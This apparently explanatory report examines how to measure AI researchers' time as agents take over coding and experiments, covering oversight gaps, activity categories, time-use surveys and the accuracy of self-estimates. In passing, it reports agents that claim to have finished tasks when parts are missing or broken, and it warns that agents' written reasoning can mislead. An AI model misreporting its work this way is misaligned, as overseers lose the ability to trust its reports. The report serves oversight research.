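# Measuring how AI researchers' working time shifts as agents take over tasks

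## What is changing in AI researchers' work, and why measure it?

AI researchers are the people who develop, test and secure AI models, including the engineers who build the infrastructure for the research. Over the past two years they have handed a growing part of their work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and repairing it when it fails, with little or no human input. Using AI to do parts of AI research and development is known as "AI R&D automation". If an agent writes the code and monitors the experiment, the researcher has more time for other work. Some of that time goes to supervision, which covers all the human work of directing agents, waiting for them, and checking and correcting what they did. Some may go to starting more projects. How researchers divide this time matters for safety, because checking an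 agent's output or actions for faults is one way a company learns that something has gone wrong while developing a new model.

### The working day

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the work of AI research into four stages. Researchers first think of ideas and decide which to test. They then design the experiment, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large one runs on many machines, and people have to watch for signs of failure and step in when a training run goes wrong. Finally, researchers analyze the results, and the analysis informs the next round of ideas.

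Most of the leading companies split these tasks between two jobs, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, track down bugs and build datasets. The two jobs overlap a good deal, and at the time of the workshop agents seemed most useful for engineering.

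Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a different mix of training data makes a model better at arithmetic. Without agents, she might spend most of a week writing and debugging the code that filters the data, launching and monitoring the runs, and plotting the results. With agents, she writes a page of instructions in the morning and starts a second agent on another question while the first one works. By the afternoon, she has to decide whether to trust a plot the first agent made using code she hasn't read.

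*When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a routine upgrade at the company that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little written context. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic adds that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

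OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday, but people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Several OpenAI teams also held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

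None of these figures measures human hours. An engineer who merges eight times as much code might spend the whole day reading it or hardly read it at all.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, were responding to a shortage of data. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, give some idea of which research tasks AI could take over, but little idea of how much it has taken over in practice and almost none of how this affects human control.

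Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which an actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it. A manager who must approve every change but cannot follow the code lacks that understanding, despite having the authority. Checking an agent's work is one way to exercise oversight. Others include deciding which actions the agent may take without asking.

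Chan and colleagues link the extent of automation to four other quantities. Suppose a team's agents now write most of its code (the extent of automation) and produce 100 changes a week that deserve a careful reading (the oversight demand). The team has the expertise and hours to read 70 of them (its oversight capacity), but with a deadline coming it reads 40 (the oversight achieved). The oversight gap is the demand minus the oversight achieved, so 60 changes go through unread. The team would need more staff or better tools to read 30 of those, but it could have read the other 30 and chose not to. Chan and colleagues stress that an organisation may have the capacity for oversight and forgo it because of cost or negligence.

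Real oversight is harder to quantify. How much a company needs depends on how one weighs safety against speed and expense, and people will weigh these differently. Chan and colleagues therefore examine what would raise or lower the demand for oversight, without specifying its absolute level. Demand rises if agents make more errors than people do, if they produce more work per day, or if faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. It falls if agents become more reliable than people. The capacity for oversight can shrink even when headcount stays the same, as when researchers who no longer work in the code lose the detailed knowledge that let them spot mistakes.

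Automation could widen or narrow the gap. In the hopeful case, agents take over routine coding and running experiments, and researchers spend more time on oversight. Agents leave extensive logs, often including written reasoning, which make their work easier to audit than a colleague's, although Chan and colleagues warn that the written reasoning can mislead. Agents can also be monitored continuously, which few employees would accept. AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read proposed changes to its code, and found in a retrospective analysis that such a review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Where tools like this work well, people could spend less time checking while oversight improves.

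The opposing argument is that researchers will use the freed time to produce more. Chan and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it deserves more attention. They note that researchers may spend the hours they gain on advancing capabilities, which speeds up AI progress and so raises the demand for oversight. The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe concluded that oversight would likely decline as AI took a larger role, because the research would yield fewer outputs that people can easily follow and competition between companies would leave less time for review. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. A company facing that bottleneck can slow down, automate more of the review, or review less.

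Checking AI-generated research is already a burden in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The Rundown AI expects a surge of AI-generated research on AI to bring a similar burden.

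The pessimistic case seems somewhat stronger, though this is a guess, because nothing about automation reserves the saved time for checking and many pressures in the industry push researchers to spend it on other things. Both cases could hold in the same office. If a researcher doubles her checking from four hours a week to eight while her agents' output grows eightfold, she spends more time checking but gives each piece of work a quarter of the attention. Crowding out means that checking falls relative to what agents produce because other demands take the time.

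### A metric for researchers' time

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics to track the direction of change. One is researcher time allocation, which they nickname "AI-powered Toggl" after a commercial time-tracking program. Software would follow what is on a researcher's screen, and an AI system would sort it into activities, from writing code to reviewing what an agent wrote. The company would then report the mean and median time share of each activity (the percentage of working time spent on it) across all its researchers, and repeat this over time.

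They expect that if researchers moved more of their time from the research itself to dealing with AI systems, this would be strong evidence of automation, of a kind no benchmark provides. They also expect the time people spend on oversight activities to measure how much oversight they perform. This second claim needs some care, because hours measure only what people put into oversight, and an attentive quarter of an hour can find more faults than an afternoon of skimming.

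Chan and colleagues partly concede this, noting that time spent is an imperfect guide to output quality. They admit other limits too. The metric leaves out mental effort, so a researcher who reviews agents' work may spend less time on a task but find it more tiring. Software will also tend to miss work away from the computer, such as thinking about a problem on an hour's walk. Changes in company priorities can shift the figures even when agents have taken over nothing new, as when a firm moves half its researchers to a product launch. The figures are also hard to compare between people with different skills or different problems, and between companies that categorize activities differently.

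The software may also misclassify screen activity, a difficulty missing from their list. An engineer with an agent's code open could be checking it, waiting for the next batch, or on the phone.

Someone still has to write the tracking software, persuade companies to deploy it and address the privacy concerns of employees whose screens it would monitor. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately feasible, expect it to get easier as AI takes over the tracking, and suggest that outside bodies such as non-profit research organisations build the tools. They also want independent parties to corroborate the results, because companies would collect most of the data about themselves and might understate how far automation had gone if they feared government intervention.

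They intend the time figures to be read alongside a companion metric, which would sample AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed each item, what defects it had, and when they were found. A fall in checking time might be harmless if defects stayed rare, but a rise in defects found only after the code is in use would suggest that the fall was harmful.

### Four ways to measure time, and what makes one reliable

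Screen-tracking is one of several ways to learn how people spend their working time. The easiest is the retrospective estimate, which only requires asking people in a survey how much time an activity usually takes them, or took them over some period. Its accuracy depends on how well they remember and how they interpret the question.

A time diary is a person's own record of a day's activities, with start and end times. Because the entries have to fit into one day, it is harder to claim more hours than the day had.

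Experience sampling means asking people at random moments what they are doing and estimating from their answers how they divide their time. If a researcher is checking an agent's work at 12 of 60 prompts, the estimated share of time spent checking is 20%.

Chan and colleagues have in mind telemetry, the records of activity that software makes automatically, such as tool logs and screen recordings. Telemetry doesn't rely on the researcher's memory, but someone still has to infer from the records what the researcher was doing.

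Whichever method a study uses, a reliable measurement has low bias and low random error, and can detect a change when one happens. For example, if a laboratory's researchers actually spend 20% of their time on checking in March and 15% in September, the study should detect that fall of five percentage points.

Random error pushes some answers up and others down. Suppose the measured time shares have a standard deviation of 10 points across people, so roughly two thirds lie within 10 points of the average. The average for 25 people then has a standard error, its typical distance from the truth, of 10/√25 = 2 points. If the study measures one group of 25 in March and a different 25 in September, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 5.5 points either side of the estimated fall, which is more than the true fall,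 and a study of this size would detect the change only about 42 times in 100.

With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference drops to 1.4 points, and the study would detect the fall about 94 times in 100. Few research teams have 100 people to spare. Measuring the same 25 people twice can work as well, because if someone's figure is always high, the excess cancels when the two figures are subtracted. If the March and September figures have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the change is again about 1.4 points.

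Bias is an error that leans in one direction, and adding participants does not reduce it. Suppose the true share of time spent on checking falls from 20% in March to 15% in September. If everyone overstates it by five points both times, the study will measure 25% and then 20%, which still gives the correct five-point fall. A steady bias therefore does little harm to a study of change, but a bias that changes is much worse. If researchers overstate checking by ten points in September, because reading agents' code has become the part of the job they notice most, the study will measure 25% both times and wrongly show no change. A larger sample would make that wrong result look more certain.

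## How should a researcher's day be divided into activities?

A study can detect a shift between two activities only if it records them separately. Suppose researchers fill in a monthly form with the categories "coding", "meetings" and "other". In March an engineer spends 80 hours writing code, and in September he spends 80 hours reading code that agents wrote. He enters 80 hours of coding both times, so the study finds no change, even if the sample is large and everyone answers honestly.

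Finer categories can also change the size of an estimate. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which then suggested the next few lines of code as a person typed. After a task of about 12 minutes, each programmer watched the recording and gave every short stretch one of 12 labels, such as "writing new functionality" or "waiting for suggestion". The programmers spent 22.4% of the session verifying suggestions, and 51.5% in the five activities that exist only because of Copilot. These labels nearly doubled the estimate of time spent dealing with Copilot. Earlier measures, such as how long a suggestion stayed on the screen, missed much of the checking because programmers often did it after accepting the code.

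### Two lists of research activities

Chan and colleagues suggest eleven categories for their time-tracking metric. Eight are research activities: writing and debugging code, designing experiments, running and monitoring them, analyzing results, reading papers, designing systems, attending meetings, and setting up infrastructure. The other three are "AI interaction activities": directing coding assistants, reviewing what AI produced, and debugging AI behavior or outputs.

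*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides the same work much more finely. Epoch modeled it on O\*NET, a US government catalogue of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. The O\*NET occupation closest to AI researcher has tasks so broad that one of them, solving problems that involve computer hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI researcher does.

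Epoch AI instead listed more than sixty tasks in six phases. The website Envisioning gives these as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The Run phase, for example, includes monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large hardware clusters healthy, and keeping the systems that serve models to the public stable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It also considered sorting tasks by stage of model development, but a task like writing experiment code would then have appeared under several headings.

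Epoch AI gave each task a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it:

- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for example to look something up.
- 2: AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything.
- 3: AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the calls and puts the pieces together.
- 4: AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
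- 5: AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

The ratings come from Epoch AI's own staff, who call them "quite subjective" and invite corrections.

The two lists share an author, Joe Kwon, but serve different purposes. Epoch AI's ratings measure how much of a task AI does, not how long the researcher spends on it, so a task rated 4 could take ten minutes a week or ten hours. That rating also combines supervising, correcting and approving, which a study of checking has to separate. Sixty tasks are also too many for a study of time. They would average 40 minutes each in a 40-hour week, and any one person would spend no time on most of them. The six phases are more useful here because they sort the work by purpose. They are a first attempt that Epoch AI based on earlier literature and brainstorming, though OpenAI has since used the taxonomy in its own reporting.

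### When one minute fits two categories

Some activities on the list from Chan and colleagues overlap. An engineer who reads a function that an agent wrote and finds the line that makes it crash is debugging code, reviewing AI output and debugging AI output at once, but the tracking software can record only one of these.

Debugging time can be sorted by who wrote the code or by what the researcher is doing, and the choice matters more as agents write more of the code. When people wrote nearly all of it, most of the bugs a researcher looked for were her own or a colleague's. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes the bulk of the code, most are now an agent's. Sorting by who wrote the code will therefore show a large shift from research to AI interaction, even if her hours haven't changed, while sorting by activity will show none. The error grows with automation, so it won't cancel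 out when someone compares one year with the next.

For some AI researchers, "debugging AI behaviour" describes the research itself. A researcher who spends a month finding out why a new model flatters its users is doing safety research, possibly without using an agent, but the list would count that month as AI interaction.

Mozannar and colleagues had the same problem with much shorter stretches of recording, which averaged about five seconds but sometimes still contained two activities. They told participants to let typing take precedence, so if someone checked a suggestion and then wrote new code, the whole stretch counted as writing. If neither activity involved typing, or both did, participants chose the one that took longer. The rule is easy to follow, but it leaves out checking whenever typing comes straight after it, so the 22.4% figure for checking is probably too low.

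*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of classifying work with AI to giving each activity a single label. In the study, 76 developers, most of them from university courses, recorded a short programming task and divided the recording into intervals. For each interval, they noted their intention, their action, the tool they used and how they felt. An interval could then have the intention of resolving errors, the action of writing a prompt, and an AI assistant as the tool, so nobody had to decide whether it counted as debugging or working with AI. A study of working time would gain a lot from recording intention, action and tool separately, though it could leave out emotions.

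### A two-way scheme

For most purposes, a researcher's day can be divided by which phase of the research the work belongs to and what the person is doing about it. Epoch AI's six phases can be used for the first division, though "choosing questions" is a clearer name than "Decide" because people make decisions in every phase.

Six kinds of involvement can answer the question about the person:

- Doing by hand: producing the work oneself, such as writing code or drafting a paper.
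- Directing: telling an agent what to do, which includes planning the task with it and writing its standing instructions.
- Waiting: doing nothing else until an agent finishes.
- Checking: examining an agent's output or actions to find faults.
- Correcting: repairing a fault in an agent's work, or sending the agent back to repair it.
- Deciding: choosing what to study, what to spend on it and what to conclude.

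Directing, waiting, checking and correcting together make up supervision. The decision to accept or reject one piece of an agent's work belongs to checking.

These kinds of involvement follow published descriptions of the job fairly closely. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents, then asked them to diagram how they supervised them. The team started with five stages that Thomas Sheridan had used to describe people in charge of autopilots and industrial robots: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The team ended with seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update the reusable material that guides agents. The eleven categories from Chan and colleagues do not include waiting.

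Records of checking time also need to show whether the person examined the agent's output or the actions it took to produce it. An agent can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the code it hands over. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents, and 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A team's code-reading hours could therefore stay the same even if nobody checked the agents' commands.

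A category that seems empty at the start is also worth keeping. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, twelve of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched agents at work, probably because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly, and they did most of their checking afterwards. A year later, 57% of the developers in the survey of 203 said they watched agents' output and stepped in when needed. The samples and questions differ too much to establish a trend, but a study that had dropped live monitoring from its form in 2025 could not have detected one.

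Six phases and six kinds of involvement make 36 combinations, which is too many to estimate for each person. A study can report the total time for each phase and, separately, for each kind of involvement, and estimate single combinations only when it pools many people's data.

### One morning, coded both ways

A researcher, for example, wants to know whether a different mix of training data makes a model better at arithmetic. The table codes three hours of her morning with the two-way scheme, and the last column shows how the same time would be classified on the single list of eleven categories.

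| Time | What she does | Phase | Involvement | Single list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:20 | Picks the next mix of data to try | Choosing questions | Deciding | Designing experiments |
| 9:20–9:35 | Writes instructions for an agent to build the data filter | Build | Directing | Directing AI |
| 9:35–9:45 | Sits through the agent's progress messages without reading them closely | Build | Waiting | No clear place |
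| 9:45–10:20 | Drafts part of a paper while the agent works | Communicate | By hand | No clear place |
| 10:20–10:45 | Reads the filter code and finds that it drops every problem with a negative number | Build | Checking | Debugging code, or reviewing AI output |
| 10:45–10:55 | Rewrites the faulty line and tests it | Build | Correcting | Debugging code, or debugging AI output |
| 10:55–11:05 | Tells the agent to start the training run and what to watch for | Run | Directing | Directing AI |
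| 11:05–11:30 | Argues with colleagues over which experiments get computing power | Choosing questions | Deciding | Meetings |
| 11:30–11:45 | Compares the agent's account of a failed machine with the raw logs | Run | Checking | Monitoring experiments, or reviewing AI output |
| 11:45–12:00 | Plots early results with her own script | Analyze | By hand | Analyzing results |

Supervision takes 85 of the 180 minutes, or 47%. Checking accounts for 40 of those minutes, which is 22% of the morning. The hour she spends on the building phase is all supervision. A form that recorded only the phase would show an hour of building, much as it might have before she had agents.

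On the single list, the time recorded as AI interaction depends on how the coder classifies three ambiguous entries. It is 25 minutes, or 14% of the morning, if all three count as ordinary research, and 75 minutes, or 42%, if they all count as work on AI output. Another 45 minutes have no clear place on the list.

Some activities are still hard to classify under the two-way scheme. Only the researcher knows whether she was reading the progress messages for faults or just passing the time. Correcting the agent's work can also turn into doing the task by hand. A workable rule is to count her time as correcting while she repairs the agent's version, and as working by hand once she discards it and starts again. Before a study begins, two people should code the same few days separately and see where they disagree.

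### Work that goes on in the background

The table correctly counts 9:45 to 10:20 as writing, but an agent was building her filter throughout, and she would have had to respond if it had stopped to ask a question. A researcher running several agents can spend most of the day this way.

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding agents at once. Participants estimated that 45.3% of their coding involved parallel sessions, 48.6% a single AI session and 6.1% no AI. Eight of the 14 usually had three sessions open. The study recruited heavy users, so the parallel share is surely higher than average. Participants said they started another agent because they were waiting for the one they had, a reason that applies more generally. Recorded waiting may therefore shrink as people get used to agents, which could look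 like faster agents or lighter supervision.

Background work also complicated a large experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). It had also sorted programmers' screen recordings into 27 kinds of activity. In August 2025 it began a second experiment, which grew to include 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, METR randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long it took.

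Some developers in METR's study found it hard to measure their time per task because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, works on another problem for an hour, and then spends twenty minutes checking the result. The task took 90 minutes from start to finish, but she worked on it for only 30. If it would have taken her an hour by hand, AI increased the elapsed time by 50% but halved the time she spent working on it. METR concluded that its measurements of time per task were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

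METR considered selection a more serious problem. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining. In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the earlier study and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most were missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, used assumptions chosen to favor high speedups and estimated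 a speedup of about 20%.

These figures all describe 2025 tools, so they are weak evidence of how fast programmers are now. The selection problem has probably got worse since then. A study of working time that asked researchers to spend some days without agents would lose the people it most needs to include, those who supervise the most agents.

### How time-use surveys count childcare

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) has an established way to count activities done at the same time, such as cooking dinner while looking after a toddler in the next room. Interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people in 2025 and asked each of them to go through the previous day's activities in turn. When someone reported doing two things at once, the interviewer asked which was the main one, and recorded the one mentioned first if the person couldn't say. The main one is the primary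 activity, and anything done alongside it is a secondary activity.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects data on secondary activities only for childcare. After the diary is complete, interviewers ask when a child under 13 was in the person's care during other activities. This time counts only while the adult is awake, and only from when the first child wakes up until the last child goes to bed. Time when an adult gives both primary and secondary care counts only as primary care.

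A diary that asks researchers for one activity at a time will probably miss most of the time they spend watching over agents, because people seem to rarely name watching over something as their main activity. In 2025, adults living with a child under six spent an average of 2.30 hours a day on childcare as a primary activity and 5.26 hours on it as a secondary activity, so a survey of main activities alone would have caught only 30% of the total. Simply keeping an eye on children, categorized as "looking after children", made up only 0.13 hours (about eight minutes) of the primary childcare.

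The two measures can move in opposite directions. Primary care of children under six fell from 2.43 hours a day on weekdays to 2.00 at weekends, while secondary care rose from 4.22 to 7.65, so whether parents do more childcare at weekends depends on the measure. *Unseen Efforts* (2026), a study of unpaid care, adds the two together to capture responsibilities that other figures miss. The sum gives a fuller picture of the load, but it counts an hour of bathing a child the same as an hour of reading while the child plays.

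The childcare rules apply to agents with small changes. An agent is in a researcher's care while it is running on her behalf and she is the one who would have to respond if it stopped or went wrong. Only her working hours count, so an agent that runs overnight adds nothing to her total. A minute she spends directing or checking an agent counts once, as primary supervision.

The comparison with childcare is weak in one respect, because a child in trouble usually makes a noise and a failing agent may not. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. A researcher can therefore have an agent in their care without noticing that it has failed.

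### Three ways to count one hour

Suppose three agents run for an hour while the researcher writes for 40 minutes, directs them for 8 and checks their work for 12.

She supervises for 20 minutes of the hour (33%) if only her main activity counts, and for all 60 minutes (100%) if responsibility counts, because she is responsible for at least one agent throughout. Supervision is her secondary activity for the other 40 minutes. The hour contains three agent-hours of machine time. All three figures are correct, so a company could publish whichever one suited it.

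Main activity is the right rule for measuring how researchers' work has shifted, and in particular how much time they spend checking. Its time shares add up to 100%, so an increase in one activity has to come out of another, and the total time reported can't exceed the time worked. It is also the natural rule for measuring how much of a person's time a single task takes. Each minute counts toward the task that has the person's attention, and elapsed time is reported separately for readers who care about deadlines.

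Measuring responsibility is useful for questions about strain and interruption, such as how much of the day a researcher has free of agents. In the same survey of 203 developers, those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. However, once at least one agent is running all day, measured responsibility stays at 100% whether the researcher has one agent or thirty.

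Machine time, such as OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, is a rough guide to how much work there is to supervise, because an agent can spend an hour waiting for a training run or writing thousands of lines of code. More machine time doesn't imply more control. Long and colleagues tested a dashboard for parallel agents with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With the dashboard, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest, on average, but did not feel significantly more in control.

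A study needs both main activity and machine time to look for crowding out. The researcher's 12 minutes of checking cover three agent-hours, or four minutes per agent-hour. If she runs six agents the next month and divides her hour as before, supervision is still 33% by main activity and 100% by responsibility, but her checking has fallen to two minutes per agent-hour.

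## How accurate are people's own estimates of their time?

The easiest way to find out how much time a researcher spends checking agents' work is to ask her. Suppose she says in a survey that checking took up 30% of her last week. To calculate that properly, she would have to decide what counts as checking, remember every time she did it, judge how long each one took, add up the lengths and divide by the hours she worked. Robinson, Martin and colleagues point out in *The overestimated workweek revisited* (2011) that survey respondents try to do this kind of sum in a few seconds.

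Suppose a researcher estimates what share of last week she spent checking agents' work. She remembers spending four hours on Tuesday finding out why an agent's filter had deleted half the data, and she guesses two hours for each of the other four days, which makes 12 hours. She assumes she worked 40 hours, so her estimate is 30%. She actually spent 9 hours checking and worked 45, so the true share was 20%.

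Memorable days lead people to overestimate their time on a task, but people also underestimate it when they forget short stretches of work. A colleague who looks over an agent's changes for two minutes, 15 times a day, spends two and a half hours a week on it and may remember almost none of it. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, note that people find it especially hard to recall things they do often and during other activities.

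The word "usually" causes a different error. *Is the workweek really overestimated?* (Frazis and Stewart, 2014) suggests that people asked for their usual hours report the hours they work in their most common week, not their average. If a researcher checks agents' work for 5 hours in each of three weeks and for 25 hours in the week before a release, her usual figure is 5 hours but her average is 10. Many people also round. Someone who rounds to the nearest 10% will still answer 20% if the true share of their time rises by half, from 16% to 24%.

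People also tend to overestimate the time they spend on respected activities, partly because they like to look good. Robinson and colleagues report that Americans estimated 1.5 hours a week at religious services but recorded about 1.0 in time diaries, and that they estimated twice as much volunteering as they recorded. They underestimated sleep and free time. Some of these errors have other explanations, such as counting the drive to church. Checking an AI system's work for faults is probably a respected activity too, so researchers may overestimate the time they spend on it.

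Finally, when people estimate each activity separately, their estimates can add up to more time than they have. In surveys that cover nearly everything a person does, the answers total well over the 168 hours in a week. Analysts can rescale the answers to total 100%, but that only works if people inflate every activity by the same factor. Suppose a researcher reports 50% coding, 40% checking, 30% meetings and 30% reading, a total of 150%. Rescaling turns her 40% for checking into 27%. If the true figure was 15%, the rescaled estimate is still 12 percentage points too high.

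### The dispute over working hours

Economists and sociologists have argued for decades about how large these errors are when people estimate their weekly working hours. Robinson and Bostrom (1994) began the dispute with *The overestimated workweek?*, which compared people's estimates with time diaries and concluded that people who claim long hours exaggerate them. The later article by Robinson and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey from 2003 to 2007. Its participants had recently finished several rounds of the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of employment, so the same people had both estimated their hours and described a day in detail. Robinson and colleagues found that estimates exceeded diary hours by about three hours a week, or 5% to 10%. The gap was similar however the question was worded.

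Frazis and Stewart, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, tried to reproduce Robinson's results and found that the main table could not be right. In one group, for example, women estimated an average of 43.9 hours and men 46.7, but the average for everyone was 43.5, which is impossible because it is lower than both. Robinson could not find the programs he had used. He had also included people who had a job when they gave the estimate but not when they filled in the diary, which made the estimates look too high.

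The table below compares the two sets of results. A positive number means that the estimates were higher than the diaries.

| Question | Robinson and colleagues | Frazis and Stewart |
|---|---|---|
| Usual hours, asked in the time-use interview | +3.2 hours | +3.7 hours |
| Usual hours, asked in the employment survey | +3.6 hours | +2.0 hours |
| Actual hours last week, asked in the employment survey | +2.8 hours | +0.2 hours |
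| Actual hours last week, against diaries from the same week of the month | not calculated | −0.9 hours |

The last row matters because people work more in the week the employment survey asks about than in other weeks. The government chose that week to avoid holidays.

Frazis and Stewart have the better case on the averages, because their figures are consistent and they published the exact definitions behind them. Their results also show that how interviewers ask about hours can change the size of the error, and even its direction. The most accurate answers came when interviewers asked first for usual hours, then whether the person had taken any time off last week, then whether they had worked any extra, and finally for the total.

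The claim about people who work long hours had a separate flaw. If 100 people all work 50 hours, and half say 45 and half say 55, everyone who reports long hours has overstated them, even though they work the same hours as everyone else. Jacobs (1998) showed the same effect in *Measuring time at work*, which compared the hours reported by about 3,000 workers with hours calculated from when they left home and returned. People who reported 60 hours or more overstated their week by 2.6 hours relative to the calculated figure. But when he grouped people by the calculated figure instead, those with long weeks understated them. Adding random errors to people's answers reproduced both patterns. So even if the researchers who report the most checking overstate it the most, those who actually do the most checking may not exaggerate.

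### Why checking is harder to estimate than hours at work

Total working hours are fairly easy to estimate, since most people have a schedule and colleagues notice when they aren't there. Jacobs cites a comparison of workers' reports of last week's hours with the records of one manufacturing company, where most workers were full-time and unionized. It found no tendency to exaggerate, but the correlation between the reports and the records was only 0.61.

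People estimate their housework much less accurately than their paid work. In a study from 1998 to 2001 that Robinson and colleagues describe, the same people estimated their time on nine household tasks and also kept a diary. Men estimated 23 hours a week and recorded 10, while women estimated 32 and recorded 17. Counting tasks done alongside something else narrowed the gap by only two hours for men and three for women. Asking about yesterday instead of last week did not narrow the gap, even when the diary covered that same day. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) reports a smaller overestimate for housework from earlier research, up to 50%, compared with 10% to 15% for paid work.

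Checking agents' work is more like housework than a shift, because researchers do it in pieces, often while doing something else, and don't clock in for it. The small errors that Frazis and Stewart found for total hours are therefore weak evidence that researchers can accurately estimate what share of the day they spend on each task.

People's estimates also match software logs poorly. Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared people's reports of their phone, internet and social media use with automatic records. Across 66 comparisons, with about 52,000 participants, the correlation was 0.38. The average report was within 5% of the average record in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so the errors had no common direction that a later study could correct for.

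A correlation of 0.38 also means that people's estimates contain a lot of random error. If the logs were exact and people's errors had nothing to do with their true use, real differences between people would account for 0.38², or about 14%, of the variation in their answers. A survey would then need about seven times as many people as a study using logs to estimate an average as precisely, or about 170 people instead of 25. These figures are rough because logs have errors too, such as counting an app as in use when it is only running in the background.

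### How much time programmers thought they spent on testing

The closest evidence on checking comes from software testing. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) used code-editor plug-ins to record the activity of 2,443 programmers over two and a half years. Testing here meant reading and writing automated tests, which are small programs that look for faults in other code. When users of one plug-in, WatchDog, registered a project, they estimated how they divided their time between tests and other code.

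On average, they estimated that 49% of their time went to tests, while the editors recorded 28%. But the errors differed greatly between editors:

| Editor | Estimated share on tests | Recorded share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 44% | 27% | +17 points |
| IntelliJ | 36% | 38% | −2 points |
| Android Studio | 27% | 51% | −23 points |

The overall estimate of 49% can't be an average of the estimates for the three editors, because it is higher than all of them. The 17-point error for Eclipse, the editor that supplied most of the data, is probably safer to use. The comparison included only 67 IntelliJ projects and 20 Android Studio projects. The small average error for IntelliJ is also misleading, because it averages overestimates of as much as 50 points with underestimates of 40 points.

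The study has some weaknesses as a test of memory. People gave the estimate when they registered the project, so it was partly a forecast. The slider on the form started at 50%, although they had to move it to continue. WatchDog missed all work outside the editor and stopped counting after 16 seconds without activity, so it would have missed a programmer thinking about a failed test. Beller and colleagues assume that work outside the editor divides between tests and other code in the same proportion as work inside it. If people do more of their thinking about tests away from the keyboard, the estimates were more accurate than they appear.

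### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

A randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives stronger evidence about perception, because it compared developers' beliefs about AI with what happened when they worked with and without it (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The design was much like that of METR's second experiment. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before learning whether they could use AI on a task, they predicted how long it would take with AI and without it.

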